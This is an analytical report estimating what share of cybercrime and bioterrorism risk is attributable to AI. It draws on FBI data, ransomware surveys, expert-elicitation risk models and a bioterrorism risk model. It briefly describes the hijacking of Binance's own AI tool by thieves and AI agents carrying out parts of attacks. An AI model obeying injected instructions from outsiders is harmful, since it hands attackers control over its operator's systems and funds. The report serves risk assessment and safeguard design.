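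The figures are therefore probably too low. The FBI thinks so too, though its argument is weak. It says the gap between the $632 million of AI-related investment fraud and the $8.6 billion total shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if the other $8 billion had involved no AI.

Other errors inflate the count of crimes involving AI. Victims of a fake fund that claims to trade with AI would presumably mention AI when they report it, even if the people running the fund never used any. Someone who sent money to a stranger after a phone call may prefer to believe that the voice was an AI clone. These errors are probably smaller than the undercount, but nobody has measured either.

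If the cases victims miss are as costly as the ones they notice, the true share of losses involving AI is about 21% if victims notice AI in one case out of five, and about 43% if they notice it in one out of ten. Both rates of noticing seem possible.

### Asking ransomware victims

A much larger figure appeared in October 2026, when Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) stated that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Semperis sells security for the systems that control who can log in to a network. The figure was reported under headlines such as CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

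*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Leaving out failed attacks is not a problem here, since they do little harm. The respondents were better placed than most fraud victims to know whether AI was involved. But even a professional who investigates an attack can rarely see which tools the attacker used, and malicious code locks files in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

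The 84% is also a share of victims, as CBS News describes it, not of attacks. The two can differ because 69% of the organisations surveyed had suffered several successful attacks within a year. An organisation that saw signs of AI in only one of four attacks could still count toward the 84%.

In the same survey, 23% of respondents reported swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home, and 19% reported that attackers had physically broken in. These numbers are surprisingly high, given that ransomware gangs usually work from another country. They are a reason not to put much weight on the AI figure until someone repeats the survey with a different sample, though they don't show that the figure is wrong.

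Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents said they were victims of an AI-based attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline number may be their sum. If it is, fewer than half of the victims reported that attackers had used AI tools of their own, and "AI-based" could still include very minor uses.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report*, a survey by another security company, found that 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. This comes closer to measuring what AI adds, because it concerns AI's effect and not just its use. The victims might be right, but it's hard to see how they would know, since they would have to compare the attack they suffered with one that never happened. An attack can also be more effective without doing more damage, if the victim would have paid the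 same ransom anyway.

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) suggests that the more dramatic uses of AI were still unusual. It describes a ransomware attack in which a human operator did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Baciu's employer, the security company Bitdefender, called it the first case of its kind it had investigated. This is compatible with 84% of victims reporting AI use "in some way" only if most of that use was much more modest than an AI agent moving through a network.

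### When the AI belongs to the victim

The 44% whose own AI systems were exploited should be considered separately, as a theft soon after the survey came out illustrates. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Futurism's November coverage of Binance's own investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews, and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

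If Segal is right, the theft involved AI, but the thieves did not need a chatbot's help, so a filter that stops people from asking a public model for hacking advice would have made little difference. Binance could have reduced the risk by limiting what its tool could do, and the developer of the underlying model could have trained it to ignore instructions from outsiders. Both measures are worthwhile, but they address a different route to harm from the filters and refusals that developers use against misuse.

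How an analyst classifies one theft like this can matter more than thousands of ordinary complaints. The Binance theft was seven times as large as all the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Adding another theft of $6.3 billion to the FBI's 2025 figures would make AI's share of total losses 26% if the analyst counted it as AI-related, and 3.3% if not. The lower figure would be better for estimating what a chatbot's safeguards cover, because the theft didn't involve a chatbot helping the attackers.

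### Counting every attack by a gang that uses AI

Before Semperis published its figure of more than 80%, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and a company called Safe Security, attributed 80.83% of ransomware incidents to attackers who use AI. The researchers listed gangs they considered AI-enabled and counted all of those gangs' attacks, without checking whether each attack involved AI. Eight gangs on the list carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the data, or 80.83%.

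With this method, the answer depends almost entirely on who is on the list. One gang, LockBit, was responsible for 815 of the attacks. Removing it would reduce the share from 81% to 52% without any new information about the attacks.

The evidence for putting gangs on the list was also poor. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That forecast, even if correct, is not evidence about the attacks of 2024. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

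Security researchers criticized the paper harshly. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense" and said that he monitored many of the gangs and the claims about them were untrue. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and said it was updating it. Siegel replied that his main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but the 80.83% does not support them. The similar figure in the Semperis survey does not confirm the 80.83%, because it came from asking victims rather than labelling gangs and the two numbers match by coincidence.

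### Reading what criminals write

Some criminals discuss their use of AI with each other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied these discussions using CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers examined 97,895 threads and read 3,203 of them by hand.

They found much interest in AI but little change in how people commit crimes. The main effects were in businesses that already relied on automation, such as running fake social media accounts, tricking search engines into ranking junk pages highly, and some romance scams. Programmers used chatbots to check code for errors or look up how to do things, much as they had used websites. Most of the people who benefited were already skilled. Beginners gained little from chatbot-written code because they could already download scripts that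 worked.

Hughes and colleagues think some people overstate how much chatbots stripped of their safeguards will teach beginners to hack. Newcomers to the forums want friends and a reputation as well as knowledge, and they learn from other members.

The study provides evidence about what criminals would have done without AI, which the percentages do not, though it gives no percentage of its own. The programmers could have kept using websites, so on these forums, at least, the share of cybercrime attributable to AI was probably well below the share that involved it.

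Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that chatbot safeguards were helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing. When forum members used AI, they mostly used mainstream products rather than special tools for criminals, so many of them presumably ran into those safeguards. But the researchers also credit market saturation, meaning that too many criminals were already competing for the same money, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed. If the safeguards did matter, they partly explain the low use of AI on the forums, and an analyst would be wrong to take that low use as a sign that there was little for safeguards to prevent.

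The biggest limitation of Hughes and colleagues' study of underground cybercrime forums is that it excludes organised crime groups and governments, so North Korea's hackers would not be in it. The excluded groups are responsible for a lot of the money lost to cybercrime. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in the FBI's 2025 figures, about 35% of all reported losses, and PPC Land writes that the FBI attributes much of it to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work as scammers. These operations have to hold thousands of conversations in languages their workers may not speak well, so they might have far more use for a chatbot than a teenager on a forum does.

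The paper came out in March 2026, so it also leaves out anything later. Its finding that beginners gain little from AI depends on how good the models were at the time. A beginner who had to correct a chatbot's broken code in 2025 was better off with a script from a forum, but that may not be true of someone with an AI agent that can write, run and fix code without help. Someone would need to repeat the study on newer threads to find out.

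### Why the figures run from 2% to 84%

| Figure | What it is a share of | How anyone decided that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | The victim mentioned AI |
| 4.3% | Money lost in those complaints | The victim mentioned AI |
| 40% | Ransomware victims surveyed by Semperis | The respondent reported an AI-based attack |
| 44% | The same ransomware victims | The respondent said attackers exploited the organisation's own AI |
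| 80.83% | Ransomware incidents in Siegel and colleagues' data | The gang was on a list of AI users |
| 84% | Ransomware victims surveyed by Semperis | The respondent reported AI use of any kind |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how much evidence each method requires. The FBI counts a case as involving AI only if the victim notices AI and mentions it without being asked. Semperis asked about AI in a survey of people whose job is to think about such things. Siegel and colleagues required no evidence about the individual attack. If the FBI asked every victim whether AI might have been involved, its percentage would surely rise, but some of the increase would come from guesses.

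The figures also describe different crimes. Most of the losses in the FBI's data are from fraud, and only $32 million of the $20.877 billion is from ransomware. The $32 million greatly understates what ransomware costs, because IC3 leaves out what victims spend on recovery. Still, so little of the FBI's total is ransomware that its figures hardly overlap with the ransomware surveys. If AI was involved in every ransomware attack reported to the FBI, and no victim had mentioned it, counting those losses would raise AI's share from 4.3% to 4.4%. So the FBI could be right about fraud and Semperis right about ransomware. An analyst who wants one figure for all cybercrime should give fraud most of the weight rather than average the two, because fraud accounts for most of the recorded losses.

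All six figures measure only whether AI was involved, and the 44% doesn't measure help to attackers. Proofpoint's 65% is about AI's effect, but it is the share of victims who hold a particular opinion about that effect.

An involvement share can still serve as a ceiling on the attributable share, as it did for the election deepfakes, but only if it isn't an underestimate. The FBI's 4.3% probably is one, so the attributable share of fraud could be higher. It could also be far lower, if fraudsters mostly use AI for things they would have managed anyway.

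For example, suppose AI makes its users 1.5 times as harmful, as in the earlier illustration, which means a third of the harm involving AI is attributable to it. The attributable share of reported losses is then 1.4% if the victims who reported to the FBI noticed every use of AI, and 14% if they noticed one in ten. So even if we know exactly how much AI helps the people who use it, our estimate of the most that a safeguard on AI help to criminals could prevent can vary tenfold, depending on how much of the AI use victims noticed.

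## How much cyber harm does AI add?

Nobody can observe how much cybercrime there would be this year without AI. Victims sometimes know that an attacker used AI, but estimating what AI added requires calculating with one set of numbers for a world without AI and another for a world with it.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, explain how to do this in six steps. They want to improve on the usual practice at AI companies, which is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. These tests don't measure harm, so they can't show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

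### From scenarios to a simulation

The first step in the method is to choose scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks into categories that give 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are realistic, likely to change with AI and, in most cases, common in the past.

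They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm per year. Separating attackers from attempts is useful because AI could bring in new criminals or speed up existing ones.

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at several steps. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. An attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the scenario, which a fault tree would show as an AND gate.

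The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to help them. The researchers use historical data and case studies, and an expert reviews the results. To test whether this review could catch mistakes, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

Nobody has measured how much an AI model raises a gang's chance of getting into a small company's network, so the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and use the hardest one a model can solve as a measure of its overall ability.

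In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI ability translates into harm. A typical question is how likely a gang is to develop a certain type of malware if it has full access to an AI model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. The work is slow because a single ransomware scenario requires 50 of these estimates from each expert.

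Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, so it doesn't mix estimates from someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals with estimates from someone who thinks it is useless. The result is a range of possible annual losses.

### One scenario in numbers

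*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The paper gives the most detail about a scenario in which gangs of about ten professionals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their files, lock the originals and demand a ransom.

The researchers estimate that without AI, ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 6.4% of them. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay a ransom. The expected loss from all ten gangs is $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers scaled up the gangs' income to the whole ransomware business, which they guess employs about 3,000 people. This gave $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

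For the AI of late 2025, the paper lists a most likely value for each factor. Multiplying these as for the baseline gives the right-hand column.

| | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $258 million |

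AI adds $156 million in harm, so the attributable share is about 60%. Each of the four factors less than doubles, but multiplied together they raise the harm to two and a half times its level without AI.

The 60% is very uncertain. In the paper's own simulation, the total harm with AI has a 5% chance of being below $9 million and a 5% chance of being above $1.75 billion. At $1.75 billion, AI would account for 94% of the harm. At $9 million, AI would have made ransomware gangs far less harmful, which is hard to believe and suggests that the baseline is uncertain too. Comparing the baseline with the simulation's most likely total, $103 million, misleadingly suggests that AI adds only 1%. The baseline comes from simple multiplication, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. That peak can be far below the average, and expected harm is an average.

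The calculation also assumes that every gang uses AI and that no safeguards limit that use. Ignoring safeguards is reasonable here because the aim is to estimate how much harm they could prevent. Universal use is a bigger assumption. If AI makes its users 2.5 times as harmful but only 30% of gangs use it, Levin's formula gives an attributable share of 31%, about half the share under universal use. Nobody knows what percentage of gangs actually use AI.

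The 60% applies only to this scenario, which covers ten gangs and about $100 million of the roughly $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so an average of their nine results would probably be too high for cybercrime as a whole.

### Human and simulated experts

The AI figures in the table come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine accepted. For the other eight scenarios, all the estimates of AI's effect are simulated, although one human expert checked them for implausible values.

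On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups agreed much less about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the increase in total harm that the human experts expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

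A tenfold disagreement about how much harm AI adds changes the attributable share by much less than tenfold. If AI adds ten times as much harm as in the table, the share rises from 60% to 94%, though the amount of money at stake grows tenfold.

The human experts' answers also had problems, so they aren't automatically more trustworthy than the simulation's. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a value for the world with AI that was a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

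### What the nine scenarios suggest

The other scenarios include amateur phishing, data theft with purchased passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against large companies, sabotage of power companies, and espionage by a leading state. With the AI of late 2025, expected harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails.

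In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This may occasionally be true, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline estimate included a small chance of very large losses. The simulated experts often replaced that estimate with a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. The espionage result is especially doubtful because the paper itself cites Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign.

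AI helped most with three steps of an attack: getting into the network, running malicious code, and what ATT&CK calls "impact", which in ransomware means locking the files and disabling backups. In a more detailed breakdown, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines were also among the steps it helped most. The pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios AI seemed to reduce the chance of getting into the network.

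None of the four main factors dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, although many people expect AI to add harm mainly by letting criminals attack more often. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. If they are right, a safeguard that only slows criminals down will prevent less harm than one that keeps their attacks from succeeding.

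Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue for publishing the numbers because critics can then see which estimate they disagree with, which is impossible when a developer only reports that a risk is "significant".

### Benchmark scores and real attacks

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a model's abilities are poor evidence of the harm it causes, because harm also depends on whether criminals adopt the model and what they gain from it. Its main example is phishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write fluent emails at almost no cost, yet the FBI's complaint centre did not find a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, which gave away domain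 names. Free domain names may therefore have mattered more to phishers than good writing.

Some scammers may not want good writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that obviously suspicious emails help scammers because only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

The six-step method partly answers this objection because it estimates the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately from their chance of success. But the experts still have to infer all of these from benchmark scores. For example, Murray and colleagues link the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, though they concede that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the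 amateur phishing scenario has the largest estimated increase.

The phishing evidence is also old, and criminals may have adopted AI gradually. The evidence shows that a large new ability can have little visible effect for a year, but it doesn't show that the ability will never have one.

Trials with people could replace some of the guesswork. Researchers could give half the volunteers an AI model and the other half ordinary tools, then see who breaks into a test network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that some cyber evaluations already include such trials, built around hacking competitions. These trials can measure the chance of success, but volunteers don't choose whether to become criminals, so researchers would still have to guess the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues add that trials are expensive, cover only the models available at the time, and are impossible for some scenarios.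 For example, researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers to attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI.

### What happens when the models improve

AI models became much better at hacking soon after Murray and colleagues collected their estimates. The AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take people. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations...*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every step of an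 attack on a simulated network.

At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task a model can handle grows almost sixfold in a year, but harm need not grow nearly as fast. Murray and colleagues also estimated losses for a future AI model that can solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. The best models of late 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. This large jump in ability less than doubles the estimated annual losses from ransomware against small companies. The most likely loss rises from $103 million to $196 million, and the high-end estimate rises from $1.75 billion to $2.9 billion.

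These are forecasts from the simulated experts. The human experts expected AI to add much more harm at both levels of ability.

Still, harm may lag behind ability for practical reasons. A gang that already has a reliable way into thousands of companies gains little from another way in. But one new flaw in a very widely used program could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary flaws.

### When attackers and defenders react

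The nine scenarios hold defences constant, which will tend to exaggerate the harm AI adds, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. BIS similarly concludes that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers.

BIS expects the medium-term effect on risk to depend on who has the most advanced tools, on the computing power to run them, and on economic incentives. Assuming that defences stay constant may therefore be reasonable when forecasting the next few months, but much less so for the next few years.

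Attackers also respond to profit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but their risk model doesn't account for this. A ransomware attempt earns an average of about $10,600 without AI and about $23,000 with it. If an attempt costs a less efficient gang $15,000, the gang would lose money without AI and stay out of the business, but with AI it would make an average profit of about $8,000 per attempt. If many gangs are in this position, the number of attackers could jump far beyond the 12 in the table.

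The jump would not continue forever, because the easiest victims would run out, companies would spend more on security, and police would pay more attention. It is hard to say whether these effects would be stronger than the ones driving the jump.

One alternative is to ask experts directly how much total damage they expect, so that they can account for such reactions. But then they have to do the whole calculation in their heads, and each may imagine a different kind of attack. Narrow questions make it easier to see where experts disagree, but they may leave out something that changes the answer. Asking both kinds of question seems better than choosing one, because a large gap between the results would show that one of them is missing something.

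### Worms and power grids

Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses, and they recommend modelling these separately. Halstead and Righetti (2026) do this for computer worms in a GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers on their own, and they study those that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry's damage was limited by an accidental off switch in its code, which stopped it after seven hours.

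The hardest part of making such a worm is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software over a network without the user doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other people had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. This suggests that many attackers can and will do the rest of the work once they have the exploit. If AI could supply such an exploit, it would remove the main obstacle.

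Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to compare a 2026 in which AI had stopped improving with one in which freely downloadable models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median estimate of total expected damage was two to five times as high with the better AI, and reached tens of billions of dollars. The estimated chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage roughly tripled.

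If AI does reach that ability, it would account for 50% to 80% of the expected harm from these worms. But if there is only a 20% chance that the ability becomes widely available in a given year, AI's share for that year falls to between 17% and 44%. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos came out, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late.

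Respondents answered both narrow and direct questions, and the results agreed on the rough size of the risk. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all the respondents had read an early version of the report. They disagreed a great deal about details, such as how willing states are to release a worm.

Attacks on power grids are harder to estimate because no past attack comes close to the size of the feared one. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US grid. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. The larger of the two grid attacks that Murray and colleagues modelled cuts off only about a million customers.

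When a type of attack has little history, the share of its risk attributable to AI can be high even if AI adds little expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic grid attack would cost $1 trillion and that AI raises its annual probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. AI would account for 90% of the risk but add only $90 million a year in expected harm. AI's share is lower for worms, but Halstead and Righetti's risk model puts the added harm at $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI reaches their threshold. A safeguard that covered a tenth of the added worm risk would therefore be worth more than one that eliminated all of the added grid risk.

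## How likely is a biological attack, and how much of the risk would come from AI?

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so any estimate of how likely that is has to start from smaller attacks. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a database that covers people and groups acting independently of any state. From 1990 to 2020, it counts 123 events involving biological agents, which killed 19 people in total. Events involving chemicals killed 965. The biological agents named most often are ricin, a poison from castor beans, and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Neither spreads easily from person to person, so even a successful attack with one of them would not start an epidemic.

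Other counts are lower than the four events a year in Tin and colleagues' data. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, such as whether a threat or an abandoned plan counts.

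Public records also miss plots that the police stop quietly. For example, the United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI).

### Who attacked, and what stopped them

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having both the motive and the means for a very large attack. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. It spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but its attempts to make biological ones failed, possibly because it could not keep its equipment sterile. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

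The case of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, was almost the opposite of Aum's. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher, so he had the skill that Aum lacked. But his suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research, and an epidemic would not have helped him do that.

Most other attackers had smaller aims or simpler methods. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult spread *Salmonella* in restaurants and grocery stores in Oregon in 1984. *The effectiveness of the department of defense's field manual 3-11* lists a 1996 case in Dallas in which someone contaminated muffins and doughnuts with dysentery bacteria. R.I.S.E., an American student group of 1972, did want to destroy most of humanity but never came close.

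Righetti writes that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult, which is partly why people rarely attempt it. Motive also matters, since most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible, a contagious disease could kill their own supporters, and bombs are much easier to make. AI could plausibly reduce the technical difficulty. It is less clear that AI would make more people want to cause an epidemic, although some might try once they thought they could succeed.

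### How loose the base rate is

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from small attacks to large ones. Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, and a chemical or biological attack becomes about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. With their assumption of one attack a year, this gives a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people.

The rule treats every attack as killing at least one person, but only one of the 42 cited incidents killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks reduces the 1% to about 0.02%, a more than fortyfold difference. The historical record can't show which estimate is better, because fifty years without such an attack would be unsurprising at either rate.

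The rate may also change over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. An average over several decades would have been a poor guide to that decade.

### Building the risk from six numbers

Because the record is so thin, Righetti estimates the parts of an attack separately. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic, in his definition, is an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His risk model has six parameters:

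1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try, which he puts at $10,000 or more.
2. Laboratory success, the share of them who could make a known virus if they tried and nobody interfered.
3. Operational success, the share of those people who could also get materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police.
4. Radicalization, the share who would put at least a month of work into such an attack in a given year.
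5. Escalation, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
6. Damages, the number of deaths if it does.

Multiplying the first five gives the annual probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that by the sixth gives deaths per year. Righetti does this separately for three groups: biologists with PhDs in laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

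Most of these parameters have little direct evidence, so he uses reference classes, which are similar events with better records. For operational success, he finds that 10 of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent succeeded. He takes his lower bound from plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 of 32 of which injured their target, and his upper bound from elaborate heists, 18 of 23 of which succeeded. For laboratory success, he uses a survey of experts and checks it against error rates in surgery.

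He looks at diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships to see how quickly people give up. He concludes that of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Because so few novices are very patient, AI that helped only them would not add much risk. It would have to help people succeed before they lose interest.

Deaths are easier to estimate than the chance of escalation, because natural pandemics have a long record. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. He puts the chance of escalation at 20%, based largely on private conversations with experts, and leaves out some of his reasoning because it could help an attacker.

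Radicalization is the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by airline pilots and plots against presidents. The rate for presidential plots seems to contain an error. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But the appendix gives 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million American adults, which is one plot per 400 million person-years, about thirty times lower. Correcting the error would reduce his overall estimate by less than a factor of thirty, because he also weighed several other comparisons.

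### What happens when AI helps

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It also helps them write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. He assumes the system has no safeguards because he wants to measure the risk that safeguards could reduce.

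The table gives his values. The last two rows multiply them together, using his 20% for escalation.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year without AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
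| Would try each year with AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic without AI | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic with AI | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

In Righetti's published estimate, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% (90% interval of 0.02% to 1.40%) to about 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). This is a rise from about once in 670 years to once in 95.

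The last two rows of the table add up to 0.16% and 1.14%, slightly more than the published figures. Righetti's figures are medians from 100,000 runs of a simulation, and a median need not equal the product of the most likely values. (His summary table also gives 33% instead of 26% for operational success, which would widen the gap.)

The mismatch is larger for deaths. Multiplying a 0.15% annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the published median is 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI. A small chance of an enormous epidemic raises the average, which is the expected harm, far above the median. If the results follow the skewed distribution that Righetti assumes for most of his parameters, the averages are about four times the medians.

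The table also helps answer a question from the start of this report, whether amateurs or professionals cause most of the harm that AI adds. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk. With AI, they account for about a fifth, and nearly 90% of the *added* risk comes from people without a biology PhD. If Righetti is right, a safeguard that stopped only amateurs could still prevent most of the harm that any AI safeguard could prevent.

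### An attributable share of 86%

AI accounts for 0.90 percentage points of the 1.05% total, so the share attributable to AI is 0.90/1.05, or about 86%. The values in the table give the same share.

The intervals seem to allow almost any value for AI's share of the risk. AI would account for 99.8% of the risk if the true baseline were 0.02% and the true risk with AI were 12.75%, but it would lower the risk if those figures were 1.40% and 1.05%.

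But these combinations are unlikely, because much of the uncertainty affects both figures. If few people want to cause an epidemic, both figures are too high, and if known viruses spread better than Righetti thinks, both are too low. The share is 87% using the two lower ends and 89% using the two upper ends. For the same reason, the slip about presidents hardly changes the share. Dividing everyone's willingness to attack by thirty would reduce the risk to about 0.005% without AI and 0.035% with it, but the share would still be 86%.

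So the share depends mainly on how much AI changes things, and two of Righetti's assumptions affect it most. One is that AI doubles the proportion of people without biology PhDs who try. If AI helped people succeed but didn't affect how many tried, the table's values would give a share of 76%.

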